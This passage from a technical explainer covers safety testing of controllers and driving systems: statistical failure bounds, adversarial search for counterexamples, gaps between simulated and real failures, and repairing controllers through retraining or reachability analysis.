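When disturbances are random, such as wind or sensor noise, a safety argument needs an upper bound on how often failures occur. The disturbances used in testing must follow the distribution expected in operation. Drawing steam flows uniformly from the permitted range doesn't meet this condition unless the real flow varies that way. The tester also has to test the finished controller, since tests passed by an earlier version don't count toward the bound for a new one.

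The limit on the failure probability must be low enough for the time the system will operate. If continuous operation of the condenser amounted to a series of separate 35-second runs, there would be about 2,470 runs per day, and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would mean a failure about every four days. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once a year, the tester would need about 2.7 million runs without a failure. These would take about 75 hours at 0.1 seconds per simulation, but about 300 years at an hour per simulation.

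A low failure frequency gives little protection against an attacker, who can search for a rare input that causes a failure and then use it every time. The safety argument has to prove that no input available to the attacker, including signals that the random generator never produces, causes a violation.

Without such a proof, a developer can claim only that certain searches failed, and should state what access and budget those searches had. A better search may still succeed, as adding gradient descent showed on the condenser.

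## Do simulated failures occur in real systems, and can they be repaired?

A counterexample can be valid in the simulator and still not matter in practice. The real system might pass the same test because the simulator is wrong. The input may be physically impossible, like a gas pedal that goes to full throttle and back every 0.2 seconds. Or it may be possible, but nothing would ever produce it. For example, a walking robot might fall if gusts hit it only when it is already off balance, but wind doesn't react to a robot's posture, and an attacker would have to track that posture in real time.

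Falsifiers tend to find violations so small that they could disappear if the model were slightly wrong, because they usually stop as soon as the robustness falls below zero. The full-throttle counterexample to AT1 reaches a speed of 120.2, so a real car that is 1% slower than the model would peak at 119.0 and pass. On the steam condenser, the violations found by gradient search exceeded the pressure limit of about 87 by less than 0.002 on average, and few models of a real condenser are that accurate. A tester can keep searching for a larger violation, but this takes more simulations.

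### Simulated failures on real vehicles

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real self-driving car on a test track. They built a 3D copy of the track from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian starts, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. They then picked representative safe and unsafe cases and ran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

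On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe again, including one collision, and 93.3% of the safe cases stayed safe. An unsafe result in simulation was therefore a useful warning, although more than a third of these warnings were false. The percentages are rough because they could come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe results. The share of unsafe cases that are unsafe again on the track might also be lower for counterexamples from an optimizer that stops just past the limit.

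A newer comparison found much worse agreement. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They tested a neural network that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. They also tried two intermediate setups in which the real car received either only simulated sensor data or real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

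| Driving system and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Real car and sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
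| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

None of the five simulated failures occurred on the real car, and the seven failures on the real car did not occur in simulation. There were few failures, and Lambertenghi and colleagues placed the obstacles by hand, so the table can't be used to estimate how often counterexamples found by a search would recur on the real car.

Most of the disagreement came from the sensor data. When the modular system received the exact obstacle positions, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard track, and its path differed from the simulated one by 0.25 m instead of 1.37 m. The simulated car also turned left too sharply, with a turning radius 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. But this difference in turning can't be the main reason for the network's false alarms, because the network also failed all five runs when it steered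 the real car using simulated images. It had been trained only on real images, so the simulated ones may have caused these failures.

Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly consider some simulators good enough for testing planning and control but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. The condenser and magnet benchmarks have no cameras, so their results depend mainly on the accuracy of the plant equations.

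Few studies measure whether failures found in simulation also occur in real systems. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Such measurements are also scarce in robotics. *EAST* (2026), for example, injects faults into simulated robots on six manipulation tasks and leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

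Testers can detect some simulator errors without hardware. In simulated robot tasks, two objects may overlap by mistake, and the physics software may then fling one away. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) replays the robot's recorded actions but limits the flung object's speed for 0.3 seconds around the error. If a failed task then succeeds, the failure depended on the simulator error. The study also makes similar changes in runs without such an error as a control, because any disturbance might change the outcome.

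### Restricting the search to plausible inputs

Test problems set a permitted range for each input. Adding a limit on how fast the input may change can determine whether a counterexample exists. In the one-state loop dx/dt = −x + w, x must stay at or below 0.5 for one second. If w jumps to 1 immediately, x reaches 0.632. If w starts at 0 and can rise by at most 2 per second, x can still reach 0.523, which violates the requirement. With a limit of 1 per second, x can reach only 0.368, so no permitted input violates the requirement.

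The limit therefore needs to be based on evidence from the real system. If the real input can rise by 2 per second, a test that allows only 1 will miss the failure. If the limit is too loose, the search may report failures that can't happen, as is likely with the rapid magnet commands that Kötz and colleagues found.

A rate limit also makes gradient search more complicated. The search can no longer clip each input value separately, because the permitted values at one moment depend on the values just before and after. One solution is to treat w as an additional state and let the search choose its rate of change, v:

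dw/dt = v

Clipping v enforces the rate limit, but the search then needs another way to keep w itself within its range.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested neural-network controllers of a four-legged robot by training a second network to make the robot fall. This network could alter the robot's speed commands, push it, or add errors to its estimated orientation. The researchers limited the size of these attacks and how fast they could change, based on experience with robots in the field. They left the joint-angle readings alone because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

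Adversaries trained this way tend to switch abruptly between extreme values, whereas real sensor errors change more smoothly. Shi and colleagues therefore added a penalty on how strongly the adversary's network can amplify a change in its input. Multiplying the layers' maximum amplification factors gives an upper limit for the whole network, so three layers with maximums of 2, 3 and 1.5 can amplify a change by at most 9. The smoother attacks still made the robot fall in simulation. However, the adversary reacts to the robot's state at every step, unlike ordinary sensor noise.

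A likelihood term makes improbable inputs less attractive to the search without forbidding them. The search then minimizes

ρ − β ln p(w)

Here ρ is the robustness, p(w) is the probability density of the disturbance, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the disturbance consists of independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, then −ln p(w) is a constant plus the sum of wᵢ²/(2σ²). One value at three standard deviations adds 4.5 to this sum, as much as nine values at one standard deviation each.

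If β is too large, the search ranks a likely run that passes above a less likely one that fails. Suppose one disturbance gives a robustness of 0.2, and a second gives −0.1, a violation, but adds 4.5 more to the sum. The search ranks the second higher only if β is below 0.3/4.5, or about 0.067. Likelihood terms are suitable for random disturbances, but not for disturbances chosen by an attacker.

### Retraining on counterexamples

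Developers can use counterexamples as training data. They search for failures, add them to the training set with the correct answers, retrain the network, and search again. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) introduced this method for the car detector SqueezeDet in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*. They generated road pictures from 14 parameters, such as the positions of the cars and the brightness. The generator placed the cars, so the correct answers were known.

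After training on 1,500 pictures, the detector found about 98% of the cars in ordinary test pictures (its recall), and about 98% of its detections were correct (its precision). Dreossi and colleagues still found 1,500 pictures, through random sampling, on which precision or recall was below 75%. They added half of these to the training set and kept the rest for testing.

Retraining the detector on counterexamples raised precision by 14.4 percentage points and recall by 14.6, averaged over five test sets of counterexamples. Retraining it on cropped, flipped and blurred versions of ordinary training pictures raised them by 4.9 and 4.5 points. Some improvement was likely either way, because the test sets contained only pictures that the original detector had gotten wrong, and a retrained detector makes partly different mistakes. The difference of about 10 points between the two methods is therefore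 a better measure of the benefit of counterexamples than the full gain.

Retraining on randomly found counterexamples only partly fixed the failures found by a different search. Cross-entropy sampling, which adapts its choice of pictures as it goes, had found much harder counterexamples, on which the original detector's precision was 37%. Retraining raised this to 59%, while the retrained detector's precision on new randomly found counterexamples was 76%.

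Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the cycle three times with random sampling. The table shows the precision of each cycle's best detector on ordinary pictures and on the counterexamples from each search.

| Detector | Ordinary pictures | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – |
| After one cycle | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| After two cycles | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
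| After three cycles | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Normal performance didn't fall, but each new search found new failures, and the third cycle slightly reduced precision on the counterexamples from the first two searches. The cycles took 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped a fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the growing search time as an informal sign of increasing assurance. It suggests that failures became rarer among randomly generated pictures, but a better search might still find them quickly.

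### Repairing a controller

Training data is harder to label correctly for a controller than for a detector. A car may be going too fast to stop by the time it nears an obstacle, so the command that needs correcting may come many steps before the collision.

Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing the controller's trial-and-error training with the adversary present. In a deliberately simple experiment, they first let the adversary push the robot sideways in only one direction and retrained the controller against these pushes. They then trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. It made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing in the direction the first adversary couldn't. Retraining on too many attacks can make a controller overly cautious, so they recommend mixing attacks with ordinary training runs.

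*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) had two language models rewrite the weights of a faulty neural network that steers a tractor. With feedback from simulations, both models repaired it. On paths not used for the repair, one repaired network had no failures and the other failed on one of 512. Without simulations, only two of ten proposed repairs worked. Proposals with stronger damping in the linearized control loop failed on fewer paths, so damping was a good indicator of which would work. Even if a network passes 512 independent random tests, its failure rate could be as high as about 0.6% by the rule of three.

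Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use reachability analysis both to find the fault and to check the repair. Their method, ReachECO, works with networks that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command per cell:

1. Compute the reachable states step by step until some of them lead to a violation.
2. Look for another command that avoids the violation.
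3. If there is none, go back one control step and look for commands that keep the system safe from there.
4. Combine the corrections so that each cell still has only one command, staying close to the original controller.
5. Repeat the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues used adaptive cruise control to compare ReachECO with retraining. Some methods were given in advance the states from which a collision is unavoidable, while others were given only the definition of a collision.

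| Method | Knew the unavoidable collisions | Proved safe | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 8.2% |
| Retraining on failures, same type of network | yes | yes | 96.9% |
| Retraining on failures, ReLU network | yes | yes | 47.8% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 12.6% |
| Retraining with an STL-based reward, ReLU network | no | no | 41.4% |

Retraining on failures can therefore produce a provably safe controller, but it changed far more of the controller's behavior. After retraining with the STL-based reward, every controller still failed sometimes in simulation, and in some runs the ordinary reward fell substantially. With ReachECO, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

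A repair may also correct a fault that doesn't exist. In another example, a car model had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis couldn't prove it safe. Changing the commands in 39 cells made a proof possible. The original controller may have had a rare failure, or the computed set of reachable states may have been too large.

The cruise-control proof holds for any length of time, but it assumes that the lead car drives at constant speed, so it doesn't cover the sudden braking that Kuutti and colleagues' adversary used to cause collisions.
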